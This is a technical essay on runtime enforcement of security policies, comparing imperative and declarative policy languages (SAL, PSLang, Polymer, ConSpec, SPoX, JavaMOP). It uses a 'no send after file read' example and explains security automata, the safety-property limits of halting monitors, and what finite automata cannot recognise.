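# Imperative and declarative policy languages for runtime enforcement

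## Reference monitors, security automata and the four policy languages

In runtime enforcement, a security monitor checks a program's actions as it runs and intervenes before it breaks a rule. The rule is called a policy and must be written in a language the monitor can use. In an imperative policy language, the policy is general-purpose code that runs each time the program does something relevant. In a declarative one, the policy specifies a set of allowed behaviours, often with an automaton, but not how a monitor should enforce it. The four languages compared here, SAL, PSLang, Polymer and ConSpec, date from 1999 to 2009, and their designers mostly had in mind Java programs from untrusted sources. People who write rules for AI agents' tool calls now face the same choice between imperative and declarative policies.

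A reference monitor is a component that takes control at every event relevant to a policy, blocks the event if it would violate the policy, and cannot be tampered with by the program it monitors. This definition comes from the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, which credit the idea to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. For example, an operating system that checks each request to open a file contains a reference monitor.

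An example policy forbids a program from sending anything over the network after it has read a file, to keep untrusted programs from leaking the user's files. An event is an action of the program that the policy can refer to, here FileRead or Send. A trace is the sequence of events in one execution. The policy allows the trace Send, Send, FileRead and forbids the trace FileRead, Send. To decide whether to allow a Send, the monitor must store whether a FileRead came earlier. The information a monitor stores about the trace so far is the security state, which for this policy takes only one bit.

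### Security automata

The policy that forbids sending after a file read can be drawn as a machine with two circles. The program starts in the left circle, "no file read yet", and an arrow labelled FileRead leads to the right circle, "file read". The left circle also has a loop for every event other than FileRead, so the program can send as much as it likes before it reads a file. The right circle has a loop for every event other than Send. Since it has no arrow for Send, the machine rejects a program that tries to send after reading.

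Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gave the general definition. A security automaton consists of

- a countable set Q of states,
- a set Q₀ ⊆ Q of initial states,
- a countable set E of events, the alphabet,
- a transition function δ: Q × E → 2^Q, which gives, for each state and event, the set of states that can come next.

The automaton keeps a set Q′ of current states, initially Q₀. When it reads an event e, it replaces Q′ with the union of δ(q, e) over all q in Q′. If the union is empty, no transition exists and the automaton rejects the trace. It accepts any trace, finite or infinite, that never empties Q′. In the running example, Q is {unread, read} and Q₀ is {unread}, with δ(unread, FileRead) = {read} and δ(read, Send) = ∅. The trace FileRead, Send therefore takes Q′ from {unread} to {read} and then to the empty set. A monitor runs the automaton alongside the program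 and feeds it each step before the program takes it. The monitor allows the step and updates Q′ if a transition exists, and otherwise terminates the program.

Security automata soon become impractical to draw as circles and arrows. Hamlen and Jones (2008) point out in *Aspect-Oriented In-lined Reference Monitors* that a policy permitting at most 1,000 read operations needs 1,001 states. Schneider instead holds the state in variables and writes the transitions as guarded commands of the form B → S, where the guard B is a condition on the current event and the state variables, and the command S updates those variables when B holds. A single guarded command can then represent all thousand counting steps by adding one to a counter if the event is a read and the counter is below 1,000. The definition permits infinitely many states. A real monitor has finite memory, but Schneider saw no reason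 to expect that practical policies would need much of it.

The automaton captures the intended rule only if FileRead covers every way of reading a file and Send covers every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of those ways may lie deep inside the system. Hamlen and Jones encountered this problem with a policy similar to the running example. They barred RSSOwl, a news-feed reader, from opening a network output stream after opening any file in the Windows directory, and they concede that malicious code could get around the rule by calling library methods that their pattern did not match. Someone who writes the policy as code must also find every such method.

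### What a monitor that only halts can enforce

Schneider's main result is that a monitor able only to observe an execution and terminate it can enforce only safety properties. His proof is based on what information is available to the monitor.

A reference monitor observes only the current execution, so the policy must judge each trace by itself, without comparing it to traces the program might have produced instead. This rules out information flow policies in the strict sense, because whether the value of y reveals the value of x depends on what y would have been in other runs. A monitor can enforce the cruder policy "no send after a file read", but this also stops a harmless program that reads a font file and then checks for updates.

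The monitor also has no information about future events. If the trace so far is unacceptable, the monitor must reject it even if a later event would make it acceptable, because the program might end before that event occurs. A policy that the monitor enforces exactly must therefore forbid every extension of a forbidden trace. Finally, a monitor that rejects an execution must do so after finitely many events.

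A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property, in the sense that Leslie Lamport had introduced in 1977 for reasoning about concurrent programs: no "bad thing" ever happens. Write Γ for the set of allowed traces, σ[..i] for the first i events of a trace σ, and σ[..i]τ for those events followed by a continuation τ. Then Γ is a safety property if and only if, for every trace σ,

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ.

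Every violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can undo it. The running example policy meets this condition because it is violated at the first Send after a FileRead.

Security automata cannot enforce a requirement that something good eventually happens. Schneider's example is a shop that takes a customer's payment and owes a service in return. An automaton can forbid the shop to do anything except deliver the service once the customer has paid, but it cannot make the shop deliver, because the shop may simply stop. At every finite point after the payment, the service might still be on its way, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Halting the shop would ensure that the service never came. For the same reason, an automaton cannot enforce a requirement that no user wait forever for a resource. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions as well as halt can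 enforce some policies of this kind.

Adding a deadline turns the waiting rule into a safety property, but a monitor that works by halting the program may still be unable to enforce it. If the policy limits every wait to a fixed number of seconds, a violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor can stop only the program and not the clock. Schneider concludes that no monitor of this kind can enforce the policy. If the limit is counted in execution steps instead, halting the program also halts the count, so the policy becomes enforceable. Being a safety property is therefore necessary but not sufficient for enforcement by halting.

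A program running under several monitors obeys the conjunction of their policies, so an author can break a large policy into small ones. A monitor for a stricter policy also enforces every looser policy that it implies. In the extreme case, a monitor for a policy that allows no traces enforces every policy. An author who knows only that a monitor enforces a policy therefore knows little about whether the program can still do its work.

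The theorem depends on what the monitor can observe and do, not on the policy's notation. A monitor that can only halt the program can enforce only safety properties, whether its policy is a two-state automaton or a thousand lines of Java.

### Putting the monitor inside the program

A monitor in a separate address space is slow to consult because every relevant event forces a switch out of the program and back. It can also intervene only where the program already hands over control, as at a system call. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) instead merges the monitor into the program. Before the program runs, a rewriter inserts a check into the object code directly before each relevant instruction, producing an inlined reference monitor. The rewriter first places a copy of the automaton before every instruction, then deletes the transitions that the instruction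 cannot trigger and compiles the rest, so irrelevant instructions get no check. For the running example policy in Java bytecode, two added instructions before the file read change a state variable, and three before the network write halt the program unless the variable still has its starting value. The program must not be able to alter the variable or jump past the check. Java's type safety ensures most of this, but the policy must also rule out dynamic class loading and reflection. The rewriter becomes part of the trusted computing base, the code that must be correct for the enforcement to hold. The slowdown depends on how often the program runs a check. Using their own rewriter, Hamlen and Jones found an average slowdown of 76% when they guarded every floating-point multiplication in a numerical benchmark, and no measurable slowdown for more ordinary policies such as monitoring method calls.

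### From SAL to SPoX

SAL, the Security Automaton Language, is the policy language of SASI, Erlingsson and Schneider's pair of prototypes for Intel machine code and Java bytecode. A SAL policy is a finite list of states and their transitions. SAL's designers found it awkward for real policies. For example, SAL cannot store a string in the state, so it is hard to write a rule requiring the same string to recur across several operations.

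PSLang, the Policy Specification Language, followed in 2000 with a rewriter called PoET. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper write in *A Language-Based Approach to Security* that one motive for PSLang was the desire for a friendlier language. A PSLang policy attaches a piece of Java-like code to each event.

Polymer, by Lujo Bauer, Jay Ligatti and David Walker, makes policies more like ordinary programs. A policy is a class in an extension of Java, with a method that runs at each security-sensitive call and returns a suggestion about how to handle it. Their publications on Polymer include *A Language and System for Composing Security Policies* (2004), *Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (2005) and *Composing expressive runtime security policies* (2009).

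By then others had returned to automata. Aktug and Naliuka (2007) kept the general layout of PSLang in *ConSpec* but removed much of its power, including loops and arbitrary data types in the security state. They wanted one language for every stage in the life of a mobile application, from the developer's description of what the application does to the monitor on the user's phone. PSLang did not suit them because nobody had given an exact way to extract the automaton from a PSLang policy. ConSpec's definition specifies the automaton for every policy.

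Hamlen and Jones published another policy language, SPoX (Security Policy XML), in 2008 and call it purely declarative. A SPoX policy lists the edges of an automaton, labels them with patterns that match program operations, and contains no code for the monitor to execute. They estimate that ConSpec is essentially as expressive as SPoX, except that its vocabulary of events is poorer.

SASI almost certainly used SAL as its policy language, although Hamlen and Jones write that it used PSLang. Erlingsson and Schneider, who built SASI, write their running example policy in SAL, and Schneider and colleagues place PSLang in the generation of tools after SASI.

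Erlingsson and Schneider moved towards code because their automaton notation was awkward to write in. Hamlen and Jones moved away from code because, they argue, code fragments in a policy are hard to write and reason about correctly, and can leave it unclear whether the policy enforces the concern that motivated it. Both complaints may well be justified, and a language designed to avoid one problem tends to have the other.

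## The same policy in SAL, PSLang, Polymer and ConSpec

The rule against sending after a file read needs one bit of memory, so each of the four languages can express it in a few lines. To keep the code short, we assume a Java program that can read files only by calling `File.read()` and send messages only by calling `Net.send()`, and that neither method takes arguments.

### SAL

```
Call(m)    ::= op == "invokevirtual" && param[1] == m;
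FileRead() ::= Call("File/read()I");
Send()     ::= Call("Net/send()V");

unread ::=
    !FileRead() -> unread
    FileRead()  -> read
    ;
read ::=
    !Send() -> read
    ;
```

The first three lines define macros, which are abbreviations that the SAL compiler replaces with their definitions before it does anything else. A macro may use other macros but not itself, because replacing it would then never end. The states follow, each with a list of transitions. A transition consists of a condition, an arrow and the next state. The policy is a text version of the two-circle diagram, with one line for each arrow in the diagram.

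Erlingsson and Schneider call the conditions transition predicates. A policy writer builds them from constants, variables, C-style arithmetic and logical operators, and calls to functions that SASI provides. Some functions are platform-specific. For Java bytecode, they return the class, method and operands of the next instruction, and the current state of the Java virtual machine. For Intel machine code, they return the operation and its operands, the addresses that the program may read or write, and the addresses it may jump to.

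A SAL state needs a transition for every instruction that the policy permits, including those unrelated to files or networks. The line `!Send() -> read` therefore covers every instruction except a send, including additions and jumps. SAL accepts only deterministic automata, but this does not limit which policies an author can express, since any security automaton has a deterministic equivalent.

SASI evaluates most of the policy before the program runs, when its rewriter simplifies the copy of the automaton at each instruction. At the call to `File.read()`, the bytecode contains both the operation and the method name, so the rewriter can determine that `FileRead()` is true and `Send()` is false. One transition remains from each state, and both lead to `read`, so the rewriter only inserts code that sets the state to `read`. At the call to `Net.send()`, `unread` still has its transition to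 itself, but `read` has no transition left, so the rewriter inserts code that tests the state and calls a failure routine if it is `read`.

When the program runs, the read therefore goes ahead, and the test at the send halts the program before the message leaves. If a predicate depended on something known only at run time, such as a file name the user types in, the rewriter would insert code to compute the predicate's value at that point.

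### PSLang

A PSLang policy first declares the variables that hold the security state, then lists the events and their Java-like code. The code below sketches this layout and is not exact PSLang syntax.

```
boolean hasRead = false;

BEFORE File.read() {
    hasRead = true;
}
BEFORE Net.send() {
    if (hasRead) violation("send after read");
}
```

The SAL policy lists the permitted steps, and any step without a transition is a violation. In the sketch, the program may do whatever the code does not stop, so events that the policy does not mention need no code.

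When the program tries to read, the monitor runs the first block, which sets `hasRead` to true, and the read goes ahead. When the program tries to send, the monitor runs the second block, which signals a violation because `hasRead` is true, and the program halts. Rewriting is simple because, as Aktug and Naliuka note, the rewriter can insert the policy author's code into the program almost unchanged.

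Schneider and colleagues call such pieces of code security updates. An update may change the security state, signal a violation or take some other action, such as blocking the event. It may also use functions, loops and data types that the policy author chooses. For example, the first block could add the name of each file to a list, and the second could go through the list and halt the program only if one of the files is confidential. A program that had read only a font file could then still check for software updates. However, the policy author must make sure that the loop ends and that the list contains the right files.

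### Polymer

```
public class NoSendAfterRead extends Policy {
    private boolean hasRead = false;

    public Sug query(Action call) {
        aswitch(call) {
            case <* File.read()>:
                return new OKSug(this, call);
            case <* Net.send()>:
                if (hasRead) return new HaltSug(this, call);
        }
        return new IrrSug(this);
    }

    public void accept(Sug chosen) {
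        if (chosen.isOK()) hasRead = true;
    }
}
```

A Polymer policy is a class that extends the built-in class `Policy`. The `aswitch` statement works like Java's `switch` but compares a method call with patterns. The asterisk in each pattern stands for any return type.

The policy author also lists the two methods in a separate file of security-sensitive actions. Polymer rewrites the Java libraries named in this file before the virtual machine starts, and rewrites the program itself as it loads. After that, every call to either method first passes control to a policy manager, which calls the policy's `query` method to determine what to do. Bauer and colleagues found that transferring control to a policy and back took about 0.62 milliseconds, and that the policy's own computations accounted for most of the run-time overhead.

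The `query` method returns one of six suggestions:

- `IrrSug`: the call is irrelevant to the policy and should go ahead.
- `OKSug`: the call is relevant and should go ahead.
- `InsSug`: the monitor should run some other code first and then ask again.
- `ReplSug`: the monitor should skip the call and hand the program a return value that the policy supplies.
- `ExnSug`: the monitor should refuse the call and raise a security exception, which the program can catch before it continues.
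- `HaltSug`: the monitor should refuse the call and halt the program.

The manager calls `accept` just before it follows any suggestion except `IrrSug`. After an `OKSug` or an `InsSug`, it also calls a third method, `result`, with the call's return value and a flag for whether the call failed. The example does not need `result` and inherits an empty version.

When the read arrives, `query` returns an `OKSug`. The manager calls `accept`, which sets `hasRead` to true, and the read goes ahead. When the send arrives, `hasRead` is true, so `query` returns a `HaltSug`. The manager calls `accept` again, which does nothing because the suggestion is not an `OKSug`, and then halts the program. If a send arrives before any read, `query` returns an `IrrSug`. Returning an `OKSug` there would be a bug, because `accept` would set `hasRead` to true when nothing had been read.

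The example policy sets `hasRead` in `accept`, although setting it in `query` would be simpler, because `query` only returns a suggestion, which another policy may overrule. Suppose the user also installs a policy that answers every file read with an `ExnSug`, and Polymer enforces the more restrictive suggestion. When the program tries to read a file, the monitor blocks the read. The manager doesn't follow the example policy's `OKSug`, so it never calls `accept` on that policy, `hasRead` stays false, and the program may still send. If `query` had set the variable, the monitor would later halt the program for sending after a read that never took place. Bauer and colleagues therefore tell policy authors to keep `query` free of side effects.

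The author must also decide whether to record the read before or after it happens. Setting `hasRead` in `accept` counts a read even if it then fails with an error. Setting it in `result` would let the policy ignore failed reads, but the program could learn something about the file from the error.

Polymer checks every call to a listed method, even one that a policy makes. If `query` itself called `File.read()`, the manager would query the policy about that call, and the policy would read the file again, creating an endless loop. Bauer and colleagues wrote a wrapper policy, `QueryCalls`, to let such calls through. A SAL policy cannot cause this loop by itself because it contains no actions.

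### ConSpec

```
MAXINT 100
MAXLEN 100
SCOPE Session
SECURITY STATE
    bool hasRead = false;

BEFORE File.read() PERFORM
    true -> { hasRead = true; }

BEFORE Net.send() PERFORM
    !hasRead -> { skip; }
```

Variables in the security state can be only booleans, integers or strings. `MAXINT` sets the largest integer, counting from 0, and `MAXLEN` sets the maximum string length, so each variable has a finite range. The example uses neither integers nor strings, so any limits will do.

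`SCOPE` determines which events belong to one trace. `Session` covers a single run of the program, so the monitor starts with `hasRead` false each time. `Multisession` covers all runs of the same program, `Global` covers all programs on the device, and `Object` covers the lifetime of a single object of a given class. Under `Session`, the example policy would let one program read a file and pass its contents to a second program, which may send because it has read nothing. `Global` prevents this but also stops every program from sending once any program has read a file. Aktug and Naliuka added `SCOPE` because case studies had shown that many realistic policies concern more than one run, and most policy languages, including PSLang, could not distinguish the current run from earlier ones.

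The rest of the policy consists of clauses, each naming a method and one of three moments: `BEFORE` the call, `AFTER` it returns normally, or `EXCEPTIONAL`, when it ends with an error. Aktug and Naliuka took these modifiers from PSLang. An `AFTER` clause can use the method's return value. In one of their examples, a program that has opened an existing file needs the user's approval before it may connect to a network. An `AFTER` clause on the dialogue box sets a variable `permission` to true if the user answers "Yes", and the `BEFORE` clause on the connection sets it back to false, so each approval allows only one connection.

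Within a clause, the monitor tries the guards from top to bottom and carries out the update for the first one that is true. Guards must have no side effects. An update is either a loop-free list of assignments or `skip`, which leaves the state unchanged. If no guard is true, the policy forbids the event, unless the clause ends with an `ELSE` update. Adding `ELSE -> { skip; }` to the second clause of the example would make the policy allow everything.

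When the program attempts the read, the guard `true` holds, so the update sets `hasRead` to true and the read goes ahead. When the program then attempts the send, the only guard, `!hasRead`, is false. The clause has no `ELSE`, so the monitor halts the program.

The text also determines an automaton (Q, A, δ, q₀), which Aktug and Naliuka build as follows.

- Q, the set of states, contains every assignment of values to the variables listed under `SECURITY STATE`. The example has two, hasRead = false and hasRead = true.
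- q₀, the initial state, gives each variable its declared starting value, here hasRead = false.
- A, the set of actions, contains the calls that match a `BEFORE` clause and the returns that match an `AFTER` or `EXCEPTIONAL` clause. A call consists of the class, the method, the argument values and the contents of the program's memory at that moment, since a guard may look up fields of objects. A return adds the returned value and the contents of memory afterwards.
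- δ, the transition function, is partial, which means that it has no value for some pairs of state and action. Take a clause with guards G₁, …, Gₘ and updates U₁, …, Uₘ. For an action a that matches the clause, δ(q, a) = Uᵢ(q, a), where i is the smallest number for which Gᵢ(q, a) is true. If no guard is true, δ(q, a) is undefined and the policy forbids a in state q.

In the example, δ takes both states to hasRead = true on a read. On a send, δ leaves hasRead = false unchanged and is undefined for hasRead = true. This is the two-circle automaton again, except that its alphabet A contains only reads and sends, so it needs no loops for other instructions. A policy may contain only one clause for each combination of method and moment, so two clauses cannot give different next states for the same action.

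A monitor can block a call before it happens, but when an `AFTER` clause forbids a return, the call has already taken place. Aktug and Naliuka therefore define the policy as the set of traces that the automaton accepts, plus those traces extended by a single return. Under this definition, a monitor that halts the program at a forbidden return still enforces the policy.

A finite Q can still be very large. One string variable with a `MAXLEN` of 20 and an alphabet of 26 letters gives more than 10²⁸ states. The monitor never lists them, since it stores only the variable's current value. A tool that had to go through the states one at a time would cover only a tiny fraction of them.

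### Memory, computation and meaning

The PSLang sketch and the ConSpec policy store the same boolean and update it at the same events, yet PSLang counts as imperative and ConSpec as declarative. A reader could draw this policy's automaton from any of the listings, so the labels add little to a description of it. They describe what else an author could write in each language, and they combine three differences that can occur separately.

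The languages differ in whether the security state has finitely many possible values or is unbounded. They also differ in whether the code that runs at each event is restricted so that it always finishes, or is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation, including one that never ends. Finally, a policy in some languages states a property that each trace either has or lacks, so it has a meaning apart from enforcement, while in others it gives a procedure for the monitor to carry out.

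| Language | Memory | Computation at each event | What the text provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | A finite list of states | Predicates, which may call platform functions | A property, once the functions are fixed |
| PSLang | Variables of any type | Java-like code with loops and functions | A procedure |
| Polymer | Any Java data | Any Java code | A procedure |
| ConSpec | Variables with finite ranges | Guards and assignments without loops | A property |
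| SPoX | Integer variables, including some for each object | Pattern matching and simple arithmetic | A property |

ConSpec fits the usual picture of a declarative language as a finite automaton with simple transitions, and Polymer fits the usual picture of an imperative language as a program with unlimited memory. SPoX and SAL fit neither picture.

#### SPoX: a property with unbounded memory

Each edge in a SPoX policy has a pattern for the event and one or more `nodes` elements, which give the value of a variable before and after. All variables start at 0, so the diagram with two circles becomes:

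```
<edge> <not><call>File.read</call></not>
       <nodes var="s">0,0</nodes> </edge>
<edge> <call>File.read</call>
       <nodes var="s">0,1</nodes> </edge>
<edge> <not><call>Net.send</call></not>
       <nodes var="s">1,1</nodes> </edge>
```

When the read arrives, the middle edge matches and `s` goes from 0 to 1. The only edge that starts from 1 excludes sends, so the monitor halts the program when the send arrives.

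These edges use the core language of Hamlen and Jones, in which any event without a matching edge is a violation, so a policy that lists only a few events forbids nearly everything else the program does. Their full language also lets an author mark violations explicitly, with `#` as the value after the event. They wrote their policy for the news reader RSSOwl this way. With `#`, two edges are enough, one from 0 to 1 on a read and one from 1 to `#` on a send.

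Hamlen and Jones say that a SPoX automaton can have a countably infinite number of states. A global variable such as `s` cannot be the reason. Every edge moves it between values that the author writes as constants or as arithmetic on an iteration variable with fixed limits, so a policy of finite length can give it only finitely many values. The infinity comes from variables that belong to objects. The following edges permit ten reads of each file:

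```
<forall var="i" from="0" to="9">
  <edge>
    <and> <call>File.read</call>
          <arg num="0" obj="f"><true/></arg> </and>
    <nodes obj="f" var="n">i,i+1</nodes>
  </edge>
</forall>
```

The `arg` element gives the name `f` to the file object whose method the program is calling, and the variable `n` counts the reads of that object. Each counter stays between 0 and 10, but the program may create any number of file objects, and the monitor needs a counter for each, so its memory use has no fixed bound. The policy still contains no code for the monitor to run, and each trace either satisfies it or does not. The language already included variables of this kind in 2008, but Hamlen and Jones had not yet implemented them in their prototype.

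The same listing also shows how a policy can state a property instead of a procedure. Hamlen and Jones give a simple way to turn edges into Java, in which a `forall` element becomes a loop that tries each value of `i`. If the limit were 1,000 reads, that loop might try 1,000 values at every read. A better rewriter can replace it with two comparisons, which check that the counter lies between the limits. Both versions enforce the policy, and its author need not know which one the rewriter chose, whereas a loop written in PSLang is part of the policy itself.

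SPoX also shows that unlimited memory does not make up for restricted computation. *Security-Policy Monitoring and Enforcement with JavaMOP* (Hussein, Meredith and Roşu, 2012) compares how several languages handle the Chinese wall policy, under which an adviser who has seen one company's confidential data may not see a competitor's. It finds the policy difficult to write in SPoX, mainly because a SPoX policy cannot call a method to check whether two companies compete. A SPoX policy also cannot store a list of the companies whose data the adviser has seen, since its variables hold only integers. PoET, the rewriter for PSLang, and Polymer can both support the policy because they let policy writers use ordinary code. The paper aims to show the merits of another tool, JavaMOP, but its claims about SPoX follow from SPoX's grammar.

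#### SAL: finitely many states and unrestricted functions

A SAL policy has a finite list of states, but its predicates can call functions defined outside the policy. In the Intel version of SASI, every policy comes with a second policy that protects the monitor's memory, and Erlingsson and Schneider define its transition predicates entirely with platform functions. One function returns the set of addresses the program may write to, and the policy requires only that the next write fall within that set. The protection therefore depends on the code that computes the set, and that code relies on information from the compiler that produced the program.

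They also rebuilt the security manager of Java 1.1, which controls whether a Java program may open a file or a network connection. Their SAL policy took up about four pages and specified where in the Java libraries checks should occur. The resulting monitor reproduced the behaviour of Sun's version by calling the same Java check functions, with no statistically significant difference in overhead. The automaton was declarative, but ordinary Java code determined whether a program could open a given file.

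Whether such a policy still defines a property depends on the functions it calls. If a function only inspects the next instruction and the program's current state, changes nothing, and always returns the same result in the same situation, the policy defines a definite set of traces, although a reader must look up the function to know which. If a function instead counts its own calls, the call looks the same in the policy text, but the monitor now stores security state that the automaton's list of states leaves out.

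Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Inline Reference Monitors*, show how easily SAL's simple, finite notation can be confused with Schneider's more powerful security automata. One slide describes SASI policies as finite-state automata and adds that they can express any safety policy. That claim depends on the automata being able to have infinitely many states, as Schneider's can. A SAL policy has a finite list of states, so it cannot express safety policies that need a count that can grow without limit.

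#### Properties and procedures in one policy

JavaMOP, the tool that Hussein and colleagues use, combines a property and a procedure in one policy. The policy author names events, writes a formula or pattern over them, and adds a Java handler that runs when the trace matches the pattern or can no longer match it. For the running example, the pattern is a single regular expression, `send* fileRead*`, which means any number of sends followed by any number of reads. A send after a read makes the match fail, and the handler then halts the program. Since the policy author can declare that the send event occurs before the call, the program halts before it sends.

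JavaMOP also accepts patterns written as context-free grammars, which can describe structures that finite automata cannot, such as brackets nested to any depth. Hussein and colleagues use one to require that a method release each lock as many times as it acquires it. The monitor may need unlimited memory because the nesting has no maximum depth, but the grammar is as declarative as a regular expression.

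A JavaMOP policy can also omit the pattern. Hussein and colleagues do this in a policy against database attacks, where Java code attached to the events keeps a set of all strings that came from the user and checks any query that contains one. JavaMOP therefore accepts policies that state a property, policies that consist only of a procedure, and mixtures of the two, so whether a policy is declarative or imperative depends on how it is written more than on the tool.

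Aktug and Naliuka object that Polymer lacks a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each construct in a language does, and they cite the report that its designers published in 2004. In 2005, Bauer and colleagues supplied one for a small language with Polymer's main features. In it, a policy is a triple of functions for `query`, `accept` and `result`, and rules specify how a program and its policy execute together, step by step. They use this semantics to prove that the language is type-safe, which keeps an untrusted program from tampering with the monitor. The rules define what a Polymer policy does at each event, but the policy is still a procedure rather than a property. To learn which traces it allows, one has to work out what its code does in every state it can reach, whereas the definition of ConSpec gives the automaton directly.

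### Why SAL's designers gave it up

Erlingsson and Schneider did not believe that either version of SASI could become a practical tool. Their main complaint about SAL was that it forces an author to compress everything relevant in the program's history into a single state with no internal structure. This is what makes a rule about a recurring string so awkward to write. Suppose that a program may connect to any host it likes, but that all later connections must go to the same host. A SAL author would need a separate state for every host that the program might choose first, and would have to know all of their names when writing the policy. ConSpec can store the name:

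```
SECURITY STATE
    string host = "";

BEFORE Net.connect(string h) PERFORM
    host.equals("") -> { host = h; }
    host.equals(h)  -> { skip; }
```

At the first connection, `host` is empty, so the first guard holds and the update stores the name. At later connections, only the second guard can hold, and only if the new name matches the stored one. The automaton these lines define still has a separate state for every possible name of up to `MAXLEN` characters, but the policy author does not have to list them.

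Erlingsson and Schneider's other complaint was that policy events at the level of machine instructions were hard to use, although the ability to check every instruction had seemed powerful. Intel machine code does not explicitly represent functions, so a policy about function calls must first recognise them from sequences of instructions that look like the usual way of making a call. In practice, the policy author had to build a small disassembler into each policy, which was awkward and error-prone. Rewriting the source code instead would have made functions visible but added the compiler to the trusted computing base. Java bytecode names its classes and methods in a form that a simple checker can verify, so Erlingsson and Schneider chose it for their next tools.

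Neither complaint was about automata themselves. To solve the problem with strings, Erlingsson and Schneider proposed letting the security state contain typed variables, including variables of the application's own types. They had also noticed that rival systems such as Naccio used Java for at least part of their policies, so programmers didn't have to learn a new language and policies had much more state to work with, but users had to trust a Java compiler. PSLang adopted typed variables, loops and functions. The string policy needs only the variables, which ConSpec later added to an automaton without loops or functions.

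## What policy code can recognise that a finite automaton cannot

PSLang and Polymer policies can use loops, functions and data of any size, all of which ConSpec leaves out. To see what these features add, it helps to treat a policy only as a way of sorting traces into allowed and forbidden ones, ignoring how the monitor responds to forbidden ones. The set of events must also be the same for both languages, because code cannot make up for an event that the monitor never receives. Naccio's policies may contain Java, but Erlingsson and Schneider point out that Naccio cannot forbid division by zero because it inserts checks only at calls to methods and constructors. SASI has a weaker policy language but can forbid division by zero because it can check the division instruction itself.

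### Counting

Suppose a program reads letters from disk, one file for each letter, and sends them. A policy requires that at no point has the program sent more messages than it has read files. This is a safety property, since the first excess send violates it for good. In the style of the earlier PSLang sketch, one integer is enough:

```
int balance = 0;

BEFORE File.read() {
    balance = balance + 1;
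}
BEFORE Net.send() {
    if (balance == 0) violation("more sends than reads");
    balance = balance - 1;
}
```

No automaton with finitely many states can recognise this policy. Suppose one with n states did. Among the n + 1 traces consisting of 0, 1, …, n reads, two must leave the automaton in the same state. Call their numbers of reads i and j, with i < j. If j sends follow each trace, the automaton must accept both or reject both, because it reads the same events from the same state. But the policy allows j reads followed by j sends and forbids i reads followed by j sends. The same argument rules out a nondeterministic automaton with n states if we track its set of current states, since there are at most 2ⁿ such sets.

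The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the number of states for any policy. Two traces need different states if some continuation is allowed after one and forbidden after the other. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, they need different states only in this case, so the smallest deterministic automaton has one state for each group of allowed traces that no continuation separates.

Strictly speaking, the sketch above is also a finite automaton. A Java `int` has 32 bits, so when reads outnumber sends by 2³² (about 4.3 billion), the counter wraps around to 0 and the monitor blocks a send that the policy allows. With Java's `BigInteger` type, the counter can grow until the computer runs out of memory.

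ConSpec requires the author to choose a limit M for the counter. With M = 100, the policy becomes:

```
SECURITY STATE
    int balance = 0;

BEFORE File.read() PERFORM
    balance < 100 -> { balance = balance + 1; }

BEFORE Net.send() PERFORM
    balance > 0 -> { balance = balance - 1; }
```

The variable has M + 1 possible values, 0 to M, so for M = 100 the automaton has 101 states. It cannot have fewer, because the traces with 0 to 100 reads all need different states. Anyone writing the policy in SAL would have to write out all 101.

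This policy never allows an excess send, but it also forbids the program to get more than 100 reads ahead. The author could add the guard `balance == 100 -> { skip; }` to the first clause, which lets further reads proceed uncounted. The monitor may then refuse some later sends that the original policy allows. Hamlen (2006), in *Security Policy Enforcement by Automated Program-Rewriting*, argues that such a monitor should be described as enforcing a different, stricter policy exactly, instead of the original policy approximately, so that the description includes the harmless behaviour that users lose. Here they lose very little if the program sends each letter soon after reading it, and a great deal if it reads 10,000 letters before sending any.

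### Remembering strings

Suppose a dialogue box asks the user to approve a file name and a recipient, and the program may then send only that file to that recipient. The monitor must check that both operations use the same strings. If a string may have up to 20 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet, there are 64²⁰ = 2¹²⁰ strings of full length alone. A finite automaton needs a separate state for each pair of strings, so it would need more than 2²⁴⁰ states, or about 10⁷².

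No encoding can reduce this number of states. Sending file f to recipient r is allowed only after the user has approved that pair, so each pair needs its own state. The monitor stores only the current values, as with any ConSpec string variable, and here they fit into 30 bytes. Limiting the variables makes the automaton finite in principle, but a tool that visited a billion states per second would still need more than 10⁶³ seconds to visit them all.

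The number is so large because an ordinary automaton needs a separate state for every string, although the policy only tests whether two strings are equal. Register automata, which Michael Kaminski and Nissim Francez introduced in 1994 as finite-memory automata, avoid this. They have finitely many states and a fixed number of registers, each of which can hold one value from an infinite set. A transition can copy a value from the current event into a register, or test whether the two are equal. The approval policy needs two states, for before and after the approval, and two registers, however long the strings are.

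Symbolic automata also have finitely many states, but they label each transition with a predicate, such as "the port is 25 or 110", instead of a single event. One transition can therefore cover infinitely many events. The predicates come from a logical theory in which an algorithm can decide whether some value satisfies a given predicate. A basic symbolic automaton does not store the values it reads, so it can check that a recipient's name is short enough, but not that the name matches the one the user approved.

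Neither kind of automaton can enforce the counting policy. Its events, FileRead and Send, carry no values to store in a register or test with a predicate, so both kinds reduce to ordinary finite automata.

### Sets, lists and guards that compute

A register automaton also cannot recognise violations of a policy that forbids a program to connect to the same host twice. Suppose the automaton has k registers and the program has connected to k + 1 different hosts. At least one of those hosts, h, is in no register, and neither is a host g that the program has never contacted. Every equality test gives the same result for h as for g, so the automaton treats them alike, although the policy forbids h and allows g. In Polymer, the policy would add each contacted host to a Java set and check the set before each new connection.

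If the program can reach only N known hosts, the set has 2ᴺ possible values and the policy is finite-state again. A ConSpec author could declare one boolean for each host. This is reasonable for five hosts, but hardly anybody would write it by hand for 5,000, and the policy needs a new version whenever someone adds a host. A data structure can therefore be useful even when memory is bounded.

Other policies need a lot of computation but no memory. For example, a rule might allow a program to send messages only to current employees. The monitor needs no record of earlier messages, so the automaton has a single state, but its guard has to extract the address from each message and look it up in the staff directory. A rule that a database query may contain only one statement also needs a single state, but its guard has to parse the query. ConSpec's guards can't enforce either rule unless the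 program has already stored the answer in a field they can read. A SAL policy could call an outside function, but this only moves the code out of the policy.

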